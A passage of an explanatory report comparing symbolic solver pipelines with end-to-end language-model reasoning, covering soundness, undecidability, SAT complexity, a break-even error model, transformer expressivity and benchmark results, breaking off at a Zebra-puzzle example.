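# Symbolic derivation and learned generation: which gives more reliable conclusions, and when

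## Two ways for a machine to reach a conclusion

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw conclusions by two broad methods. In symbolic derivation, a program applies explicit inference rules to statements in a formal language, such as logic, until it derives the conclusion. In end-to-end generation, a trained neural network produces the answer without using an outside reasoning program, though it may write out its reasoning first. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way when they answer without tools.

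The two methods fail differently. A second program can check each step of a derivation, but someone first has to translate the problem into the formal language. A language model takes the question in ordinary words, but it can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

### A benefit claim in first-order logic

Suppose a city pays a heating allowance, and an official has to decide whether an applicant named Dana qualifies. The file contains three facts: Dana lives in the city, is retired and has a low income. The regulations contain two rules. Anyone who is retired and has a low income counts as a priority case, and any priority case who lives in the city is eligible.

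First-order logic is a formal language with names for individuals, predicates for their properties and relations, and quantifiers such as ∀ ("for every"). With ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", the file and the regulations become five statements:

- Fact 1: Resident(dana)
- Fact 2: Retired(dana)
- Fact 3: LowIncome(dana)
- Rule 1: ∀x (Retired(x) ∧ LowIncome(x) → Priority(x))
- Rule 2: ∀x (Priority(x) ∧ Resident(x) → Eligible(x))

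The derivation needs only a few inference rules. One replaces the variable x with a name, another joins two established statements with "and", and a third, modus ponens, yields B from A and "if A then B".

| Step | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retired(dana) ∧ LowIncome(dana) | Facts 2 and 3, joined |
| 2 | Retired(dana) ∧ LowIncome(dana) → Priority(dana) | Rule 1, with dana for x |
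| 3 | Priority(dana) | Steps 1 and 2, modus ponens |
| 4 | Priority(dana) ∧ Resident(dana) | Step 3 and Fact 1, joined |
| 5 | Priority(dana) ∧ Resident(dana) → Eligible(dana) | Rule 2, with dana for x |
| 6 | Eligible(dana) | Steps 4 and 5, modus ponens |

A program that derives answers from formal statements in this way is called a solver. The term covers theorem provers, which search for proofs; constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a set of conditions; and logic-programming engines, which answer queries against stored facts and rules. Some solvers start from the facts and apply every rule that fits until the goal appears. Others, including those for the programming language Prolog, start from the goal and work backwards. To establish Eligible(dana), for example, they try to establish Priority(dana) and Resident(dana). Either way, a checker can verify the finished steps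 without repeating the search.

The inference rules in the table are sound, meaning they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. So if all five statements are true, Dana is eligible. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true, so if the file lists the wrong income for Dana, the answer may be wrong even though every step follows.

Symbolic programs differ in how they treat missing information. Without Fact 3, neither "Dana is eligible" nor "Dana is not eligible" follows in classical logic, so a theorem prover can report at most that it has proved neither. A Prolog engine treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it would answer "no". An official who reads that answer has to know which convention the program follows.

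Most of the difficulty in a real case comes before step 1, in formalisation, which is the translation of a statement from ordinary language into a formal one. It is called autoformalisation when a model does it. The translation above turns "low income" into a single predicate, where a real regulation would set a threshold, define a household and fix a date. A formalisation is faithful if it means the same as the original, and a solver cannot check this. If Rule 1 had "or" in place of "and", the solver would still accept it and would give priority to every retired person in the city, whatever their income.

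Mathematicians who want machine-checked results use a proof assistant, such as Lean. People or programs write proofs in a formal language, and the software checks each step. A small part of the software, the kernel, makes the final check of every proof, which limits how much code people have to trust. As long as the kernel is correct, it will reject an invalid proof, even if the search routines or language model that suggested the steps made many errors.

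### The same claim put to a language model

A language model can take Dana's file in plain English. It might write: "Dana is retired and has a low income, so Dana is a priority case. Priority cases who live in the city are eligible. Dana lives in the city, so Dana qualifies." Reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought. This one matches the derivation almost line for line, although the model produced it by a different process.

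The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Suppose the text has reached "Dana is therefore". The network might give "eligible" a probability of 96%, "not" 3% and all other tokens 1% combined (these figures are invented). If the program picks "not", the answer continues from there, quite possibly with a plausible reason why Dana isn't eligible.

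A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely token. At zero, the sampler always picks that token. This removes randomness, but if training has made the wrong token most likely, the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

This loop doesn't require the network to apply Rule 1. The network favours "eligible" because of regularities it learned in training, which are often good enough to reproduce valid reasoning, but no inference rule blocks an invalid continuation. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count this among the main limitations of purely neural models, which compute probabilities over possible outcomes, including some that may violate a constraint the user needs satisfied.

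Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe both methods with one piece of notation. Let Q be the problem, K the background knowledge and z₁, ..., zₙ the steps of reasoning, the last of which is the answer. Each step depends on everything before it:

zᵢ = gᵢ(Q, K, z₁, ..., zᵢ₋₁)

In deduction, the function g applies logical rules. A language model approximates g by predicting tokens, and small inaccuracies can grow as later steps build on earlier ones. If every step had an independent 99% chance of being right, all the steps in a 50-step chain would be right only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). This estimate is rough because errors are not independent and a model can correct earlier mistakes. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues describe writing some step zᵢ in symbolic form and passing it to an external program, which returns a later step zⱼ directly.

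The language model, however, can interpret wording that nobody has defined for it. If the file reads "draws a pension and gets by on very little", the model can connect those words with "retired" and "low income". A solver that has only the predicates listed above cannot derive anything from that description.

### What "neurosymbolic" covers

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The term is broad, and the systems it covers differ considerably in what they guarantee about their conclusions.

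In a solver pipeline, a language model translates the problem and a solver derives the answer. Logic-LM and LINC, two early examples from 2023, translate questions into logical formulas. LLM+P applies the same approach to planning. The model describes the task in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planner called Fast Downward finds the plan. In Dana's case, the model would write the five formal statements and the solver would produce the six steps. Soundness would cover only the solver's steps. Belle and Marcus put ChatGPT's link to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha in the same category. A question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo becomes a formal lookup, so the model no longer has to produce the figure from its weights.

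Another group of systems has the model write a program and then runs it. PAL (Program-Aided Language Model) and Program of Thoughts express the reasoning as Python code and leave the computation to an interpreter. Chain of Code also lets the language model imitate the interpreter on lines that will not run, so part of the execution is generated and no longer exact. Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same sense as adding a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The two differ in practice because an interpreter executes whatever the model wrote, including a bad inference, while a sound logic solver takes only steps that follow from its premises.

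Logic can also sit inside the network's training. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compare three toolkits for this, DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS, partly on a standard exercise in which the system sees images of two handwritten digits and learns to give their sum. The training data contain the sums but no labels for the single digits. In a probabilistic logic program such as DeepProbLog, a network supplies probabilities for each digit and the logical part defines addition, so the probability of a total of 3 is

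P(total = 3) = P₁(0)P₂(3) + P₁(1)P₂(2) + P₁(2)P₂(1) + P₁(3)P₂(0)

where P₁ and P₂ are the network's probabilities for the first and second image. The formula is differentiable, so an error in the total can adjust the digit recogniser, which learns to read digits from sums alone. Other methods add logical rules to the training objective as a penalty. That is a weaker arrangement: Belle and Marcus warn that a network may not obey such rules once training is over.

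Solvers can also produce training data. LogiPT is trained to imitate the recorded derivations of logic solvers. Those derivations are sound, but if no solver runs when LogiPT answers a question, the answer still comes from end-to-end generation.

Researchers disagree about which methods should be called neurosymbolic. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a method only if it has an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, and those operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. A chain of thought does not qualify, however logical it reads. A call to an outside tool qualifies only when it produces something like a query or a program that an explicit procedure then executes or checks.

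Anyone interpreting a test score needs to know whether symbolic tools helped produce it. Belle and Marcus complain that developers do not always acknowledge the symbolic tools inside their products, which leads people to credit the language model with reasoning that a code interpreter did. From here on, this report mostly compares solver pipelines with end-to-end generation. Both can start from an identically worded question, but they differ in what produces the answer.

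### From hand-written rules to machine-written ones

The first commercially successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that engineers had gathered from human specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, had about 450 rules and matched some experts. Each new field needed its own rules, which people had to write and maintain. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to put common sense into logical form. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. From axioms about children, love and smiling, it can conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects in the same article that such rules have many exceptions,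 such as people who don't love their children. Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline of rule-based systems to the labour of defining predicates and rules for every task, poor handling of messy real-world data and slow computation.

Neural networks, which learn from data instead, overtook symbolic systems in the early 2010s, and language models later began to take over the writing of formal statements. Early results were poor. For a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3 to express in Cyc's language a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Progress after that was quick. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a language model feeds a search through formal proofs in Lean, helped reach silver-medal standard on problems from the International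 Mathematical Olympiad, and the company's later AlphaProof Nexus solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models can now do much of the writing that made expert systems so expensive, but it is harder to check whether their formal statements mean what the original words meant.

### The dispute over built-in structure

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no, and that most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary. Marcus is the best-known advocate of that view. The best-known argument against it comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

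Belle and Marcus argue that logical reasoning must work regardless of whom it is about. A valid inference about Dana stays valid if another name replaces Dana's, and a relation such as "older than" works the same way for any pair of people. Language models, they argue, may do well on tasks from their training but do poorly on slight variations, so a logical solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. They add that neural networks need a great deal of data and that it is hard to build existing expert knowledge into them. According to Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about the positions of objects in a scene. With a symbolic component for the relations, a tenth of that number was enough, and 1% still gave 92% accuracy.

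In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus relies on a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of pieces between pegs without placing a larger piece on a smaller one. A system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely learned robot-control model. On a four-block version not used in training, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, while the learned models never finished. Marcus acknowledges that the combined system was purpose-built, and calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point and "not a panacea". The puzzle also suits a planner especially well because a designer can write down its few exact rules in advance.

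Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of AI that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term but later holds progress back. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a research project, general methods that use more of it perform better. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

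Sutton had not softened his view by 2025, when he said, "Adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake," as Scientific American reports. Critics answer that the essay underrates the symbolic parts of successful systems. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, for example, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

The two positions only partly match the two methods. Sutton favours search and learning, and a theorem prover is a search program. His essay criticises people for building their own discoveries about a subject into the machine. MYCIN's 450 medical rules fit that description better than modus ponens does. He also does not defend language models as they stand. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn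 continually from their own experience.

Both camps can cite a result from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99% with a different software set-up around the model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found that the model kept a compact symbolic record of each environment, with positions, lengths and the effect of each control. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. A follower of Sutton could reply that the model learned to write those symbols without an engineer supplying them. Unless a separate program works out the next move from such a record, the record is part of the model's chain of thought, and no inference rule guarantees what the model concludes from it.

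## What theory guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Soundness promises a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Logicians write this as

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ

where Γ is the set of premises and φ the conclusion. The sign ⊢ means that the rules lead from Γ to φ, and ⊨ means that no possible situation makes every premise true and φ false. Logicians prove soundness one rule at a time. Modus ponens passes because B is true wherever A and "if A then B" are both true. Since each step preserves truth, so does a chain of any length, and a derivation of ten thousand steps is as safe as the six steps in Dana's case.

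A soundness proof does not cover the facts in the file, the translation or the solver's code, and one wrong premise can lead to more than one wrong answer. Suppose the translator adds a rule that homeowners are never priority cases, overlooking an exception for retired people, and Dana owns a home. The premises now yield both Priority(dana) and its negation. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. From A we get "A or B" for any B, and from "A or B" together with "not A" we get B. A theorem prover could then use only valid steps to prove both that everyone in the city is eligible and that nobody is.

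### Questions that no program can settle

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid, meaning true in every situation. The usual proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. For any program, one can write a formula that is valid exactly when the program stops. A method for deciding validity would therefore also decide halting, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

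A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever if the formula is not valid. Users therefore set a time limit. If the prover reaches it without finding a proof, they don't know whether no proof exists or the search just needed more time.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models face the same limit. Suppose a model answered every halting question with yes or no and got only finitely many wrong. A program could store the correct answers to those questions in a table and use the model for the rest. That program would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so any model that answers every halting question must get infinitely many wrong. The same limit applies to checking whether a set of axioms contains a contradiction. A sound prover avoids wrong answers by sometimes giving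 none. A language model can also decline to answer, but nothing in the way it generates text ensures that it declines on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

This limit doesn't affect Dana's case, which involves a finite list of named people. A program can replace each rule with one copy per person and decide the question in a finite number of steps. Designers often restrict rule languages so that every question stays decidable. Restricting the solver in this way doesn't help with the translation, since faithful autoformalisation is not computable in general.

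### The cost of search

A decidable question can still take too long to answer. The standard example is SAT, where a solver looks for true-or-false settings that satisfy a formula. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, though checking any one of them is quick, whatever proposed it. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, in which case no method can solve every SAT problem quickly.

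Until recently many researchers also accepted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. Under it, any method for 3SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time that grows like 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

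2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It still grows faster than n to any fixed power below one, such as n^0.99, so it does not refute an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Brunner and colleagues show that many published lower bounds hold under this weaker assumption with only slightly smaller exponents.

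The new algorithms do not yet help people who use solvers. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the problem size at which Anthropic's method starts to beat the best earlier ones. Even after improvements, the estimated size for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Solvers often finish quickly on formulas from real tasks, because these tend to have structure that lets the solver rule out huge groups of settings at once, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular formula has that structure.

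### A break-even model

When the solver finishes, it adds no errors, so a pipeline's accuracy depends on the translation into formal language. In end-to-end generation, any step can introduce an error.

Suppose a language model gets each reasoning step right with probability p, and a question takes n steps. If errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, generation succeeds with probability pⁿ. If the pipeline has to translate m sentences and gets each one right with probability t, it succeeds with probability tᵐ, regardless of n. The table uses invented but plausible values: p = 0.98, t = 0.99 and m = 20.

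| Reasoning steps | End-to-end generation | Solver pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 15 | 74% | 82% |
| 30 | 55% | 82% |

Generation wins on short problems and the pipeline on long ones. They break even at

n* = m × ln t / ln p ≈ m × (1 − t) / (1 − p)

which is close to 10 steps here. The approximation on the right is easy to read: it is the number of translation errors to expect, divided by the error rate per step. If translation accuracy falls to 95%, the break-even point moves out to about 51 steps. A long document that needs only a little reasoning favours generation, and a few dense rules with many consequences favour the solver.

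The same language model usually translates for the pipeline, so a better model is likely to raise both p and t. Suppose both error rates fall to a tenth, giving p = 0.998 and t = 0.999. The break-even point stays near 10 steps, but at 15 steps generation succeeds 97% of the time and the pipeline 98%, so the pipeline's lead shrinks from eight percentage points to one. For a strong model, the pipeline's accuracy advantage may be too small to matter except on very long derivations.

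### Where the assumptions fail

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for generation by assuming that steps fail independently and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) derives exponential decay differently, from the idea that accuracy on two unrelated questions asked together should equal the product of the separate accuracies. Real chains of thought break the first paper's two assumptions, and not always in the same direction.

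Errors tend to cluster. A model that makes no errors on 90% of problems but gets only 80% of steps right on the other 10% has an average accuracy of 98% per step. At 15 steps, it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁵), far above the 74% in the table. Clustering also helps the pipeline, because a model that misreads the word "unless" will misread it throughout one document but do no harm in documents without it.

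Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found in tests that errors cluster within a chain of thought, with an error at one step making an error at the next more likely. They also argue that the error rate rises as a chain gets longer, because the model's attention to its earlier results becomes more diffuse. This rise counts against generation. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, they estimate it at about 0.1 percentage points per step. Adding this to the 2% per-step error rate in the table lowers success at 15 steps from 74% to 65% and moves the break-even point from 10 steps to about 8. They fitted this slope to overall accuracy and did not measure it step by step, so it is a rough guide at best.

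A model can also catch its own mistakes. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes training a network to do this by randomly corrupting some of its internal values, so that it had to learn to detect and correct a wrong value before continuing. If a model repairs half of its errors, p effectively rises from 0.98 to 0.99 and the break-even point doubles to about 20 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the break-even point moves to about 100 steps. Of the corrections to the simple model, this one probably matters most for current systems, which often check and revise their work in long chains of thought.

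A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. On a yes-or-no question, a model that has made a mistake still has perhaps an even chance of being right, which would raise its success rate at 15 steps from 74% to 87%. If a bad translation makes the solver fail and the pipeline gives no answer, the pipeline stays at 82%, and generation leads until about 22 steps. These lucky guesses raise the score without showing that the reasoning was sound. Something similar can happen on other kinds of questions. Guo and colleagues graded their puzzles by replaying the model's moves and checking the final position, so a model could describe an intermediate position wrongly and still get full marks.

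The formula for the pipeline is too pessimistic when a mistranslated sentence plays no part in the derivation, and too optimistic in ignoring the number of steps. In tests on translating tax law into formal rules, *Law And Order* (2026) found errors concentrated in cases with longer chains of calculation. This can happen even when the solver makes no mistakes, because a longer calculation uses more of the translated rules and is more likely to include a mistranslated one. The formula also does not account for a solver that runs out of time.

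### What transformers can compute

The break-even model takes p as given. Separate theoretical work concerns whether a language model could carry out long derivations at all, even with ideal weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which updates the representation of every token using information from other tokens. A transformer that answers immediately therefore performs the same number of sequential steps whether the problem is short or long.

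Under realistic limits on numerical precision, everything such a transformer can compute lies in a class called TC⁰, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT and majority vote), where the number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists problems that lie outside TC⁰ if standard conjectures hold. They include deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another, and Horn-clause satisfiability, which is very close to Dana's case. Rules of the form "if A and B, then C" are Horn clauses, and both of the city's rules take that form once Dana's name replaces x.

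A chain of thought helps because the model can use its own written tokens as memory. How much it helps depends on how many steps the model may write.

| Written steps, for an input of length N | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log N | At most what a computer with logarithmic memory can |
| About N | At least everything a finite-state machine can |
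| A polynomial in N | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |

In the proof for the later rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the network adds up all past movements along the tape to get its current position, then retrieves what the machine wrote the last time it was there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

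The limit in the first row applies to the strongest current models only when they have to answer immediately, because they otherwise write long chains of thought. Even then, it concerns problems of unlimited length, and a network with many layers may handle every case a user is likely to bring. The limit also rests on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a widely used assumption of this kind can be false.

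The encouraging rows need as much care, because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The proofs also use idealised parts. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, for instance, attention is equal across a selected set of tokens and exactly zero elsewhere. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting such results with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. Most importantly, the constructed transformer never makes a mistake (its p is 1). The theory thus rebuts the objection that end-to-end generation cannot perform long derivations even in principle, but it doesn't estimate how often a trained model gets them right. Search also remains hard when the model writes more steps. If P and NP differ, a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps cannot solve every SAT problem.

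### Symbols inside the network

So far the comparison has treated rules and networks as opposites. There is some evidence that they are not. In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for a network to store symbolic structure in vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with. Simply adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" loses the word order, so that "dogs chase cats" would look the same. Smolensky's solution pairs each element, or filler, with a role such as subject or object:

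E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b

Here f and r are the vectors for a filler and its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W then stretches the sum and b shifts it to fit the network's format.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop this structure without anyone building it in. Their main test used GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They fitted the equation to the model's internal vectors and then replaced the vectors for the task's input, at every token and layer, with the equation's output. They did not change the vectors for the instructions or the part of the process that generates the answer. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage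 points on any task.

They could also edit a single element. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8, and the model's answer correctly changed from −14 to −34. Over 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average. These predictable effects are good evidence that the network uses such a structure. They also weaken the suspicion that a network cannot keep an individual separate from their role, which matters for Belle and Marcus's point that an inference about Dana should work for anyone.

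None of this makes the network's reasoning logically sound. The equation describes how the model stores a problem, but the original network still works out the answer, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how it processes the stored structure. On syllogisms, the task closest to the derivations discussed here, GPT-OSS was right only 76% of the time. Closely matching its internal vectors reproduces that performance but doesn't improve the reasoning.

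The structure is also inexact. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. It recovered the whole sentence 71% of the time from the model's own vectors and 96% of the time from the equation's cleaner version of them. They conclude that networks realise symbol systems "approximately rather than precisely". Soundness requires precision, because a rule that yields a false conclusion from even one set of true premises is unsound, however well it does on average. In Dana's case, even if we knew exactly how the network stores "retired" and "low income", we still would not know whether it then applies Rule 1.

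## Controlled comparisons on logic and constraint problems

The break-even model depends on how often a language model gets a reasoning step wrong and how often it mistranslates a sentence. These rates cannot be derived from theory, so experiments estimate them by having the same model solve each problem twice, once by chain of thought and once through a solver pipeline.

### Early gains for solver pipelines

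Logic-LM and LINC, the two pipelines from 2023, and CLOVER, from 2024, all beat chain of thought when run on the GPT-4 models of the time. Much of the evidence comes from two tests. In ProofWriter, the system reads facts and rules in short English sentences and must decide whether a further statement is true, false or undetermined. In LogicalDeduction, it must work out the order of several objects, such as five vehicles ranked by age, from a handful of clues. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compiles the reported gains given below in percentage points.

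| Pipeline | Language model | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | +11.6 | +12.4 |
| LINC | GPT-4 | +26.0 | – |
| CLOVER | GPT-4o | +18.7 | +5.3 |

Logic-LM, LINC and CLOVER also benefited from steps other than the solver. Logic-LM sent the solver's error messages back to the model for another try, LINC took a majority vote over several translations, and CLOVER translated sentences in parts and checked their meaning. Extra attempts can also improve a chain of thought, so the gains of these systems overstate what the solver added.

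### Near-equal scores on standard tests

Wang and colleagues removed these aids. The model wrote either one chain of thought or one translation, with no retries or voting. They used 600 problems from ProofWriter, 300 from LogicalDeduction and 500 from PrOntoQA. PrOntoQA is a true-or-false test about made-up categories such as "jompus" and "wumpus", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Ordinary code converted the model's formulas into the solver's language. If a translation was malformed, the system picked an answer at random.

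All four commercial models, released in 2025, scored 100% on PrOntoQA with both methods. The other two tests left only slightly more room for improvement. In each pair of figures, the first is for chain of thought and the second is for the pipeline. The last column shows the average difference across all three tests.

| Model | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
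| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 99.3% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.6% | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 99.7% / 98.7% | −0.25 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of the pipelines' early lead to training that teaches models to reason at length, and add that the tests may now be too easy or too familiar. The pipeline's small advantage on ProofWriter is uncertain because its prompt contained three worked examples, while the chain-of-thought prompt contained none. When GPT-5 also got examples, its chain of thought reached 99.6%, above the pipeline. Three of the four pipelines scored 98.66%, or about eight errors in 600 problems, with almost no variation between runs. The most likely cause is something the pipelines share, such as the conversion code, because different models would rarely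 mistranslate equally often.

Results varied much more among smaller models. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 2 to 10 points higher with the solver on all three tests. Google's Gemma3-27B gained 8 points on ProofWriter but lost 8 and 9 on the other two. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, fell from 98.8% to 45.0% on ProofWriter, although its chain of thought was as good as the full model's. Evidently, a model can reason well and still be unable to write the notation a solver needs. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 models tried to solve the problems in plain language instead of translating them as instructed. Their execution rate, the share of problems for which the solver accepts the translation and runs, was close to zero.

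### Longer derivations

Problems in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA need at most five reasoning steps, so Wang and colleagues generated new ones that need up to 17. They do not name the model that produced their results on these problems, but it was almost certainly GPT-5, because their analysis of wrong answers on the same data uses GPT-5's chains of thought.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver pipeline | Pipeline's lead (points) |
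|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.3 |

From the shortest problems to the longest, the pipeline retained 76.7% of its accuracy (73.7 divided by 96.0) and chain of thought retained 62.2%. The chain-of-thought column fits the formula pⁿ well. With p = 0.967 and n at the middle of each range, the formula predicts 95%, 87%, 78%, 68% and 59%.

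The pipeline's accuracy fell too, as *Law And Order* found for tax rules. In these problems, the model named and reused predicates less consistently as derivations grew longer.

The overall scores also make the longest problems look easier than they were. The accuracies by answer type imply that 119 of the 300 problems at 14–17 steps were undetermined (neither the statement nor its negation followed). On those, chain of thought scored 94% and the pipeline 98%. On the 181 problems where a derivation did exist, chain of thought was right only 36% of the time and the pipeline 57%, a wider gap than in the overall scores. Both methods probably did better on undetermined problems because a lost step or a mistranslated rule breaks the derivation and makes "undetermined" the natural answer, which is correct by luck when the problem really is undetermined.

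Irrelevant material had a smaller effect than length. Wang and colleagues added copies of some facts and rules with the people's names changed, and neither method got steadily worse as the number of copies grew. Valid rules that led to irrelevant conclusions did more harm. As these became more common, chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the pipeline from 86.7% to 83.7%. On the roughly one-fifth of the 4,500 generated problems with the fewest rules, chain of thought scored 89.0% and the pipeline 90.9%. On those with the most rules, they scored 65.1% and 75.7%. But problems with more rules may also need more steps, so the number of rules may not be the cause.

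The way these problems were made probably favours the solver. A prover built each derivation in formal logic, which also supplied the correct answer, and a language model then put the formulas into English. Every sentence therefore started as a formula, and most are as simple as "If Teresa attends gym, then she practices yoga." Sentences in a real regulation may have no exact equivalent in formal logic, so Wang and colleagues treat the pipeline's advantage as an upper bound. However, the ban on retries puts the pipeline at a disadvantage, because in practice it can often repair a translation that the solver rejects.

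Wang and colleagues also had a language model answer each problem from the English text, and they discarded the problem if that answer disagreed with the prover's. This filter removes badly worded problems, but it also removes sound problems that the model found too hard, which should help chain of thought. The size of the effect is unclear because they do not say which model did the filtering. That model cannot have answered exactly as the tested model did, since the tested model still got 41% of the longest problems wrong.

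### Puzzles that need search

In a ProofWriter problem, a solver can apply rules until it derives the answer. Other problems require trying possibilities and abandoning the ones that fail. The standard examples are Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each person owns, drinks or drives.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo live in three houses in a row, and one drinks tea, one coffee and one milk. Ana lives directly to the left of the coffee drinker, Ben drinks milk, and the milk drinker does not live in the first house. If each name and drink stands for a house number, the clues become three constraints:

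- Ana + 1 = coffee
- Ben = milk
- milk ≠ 1

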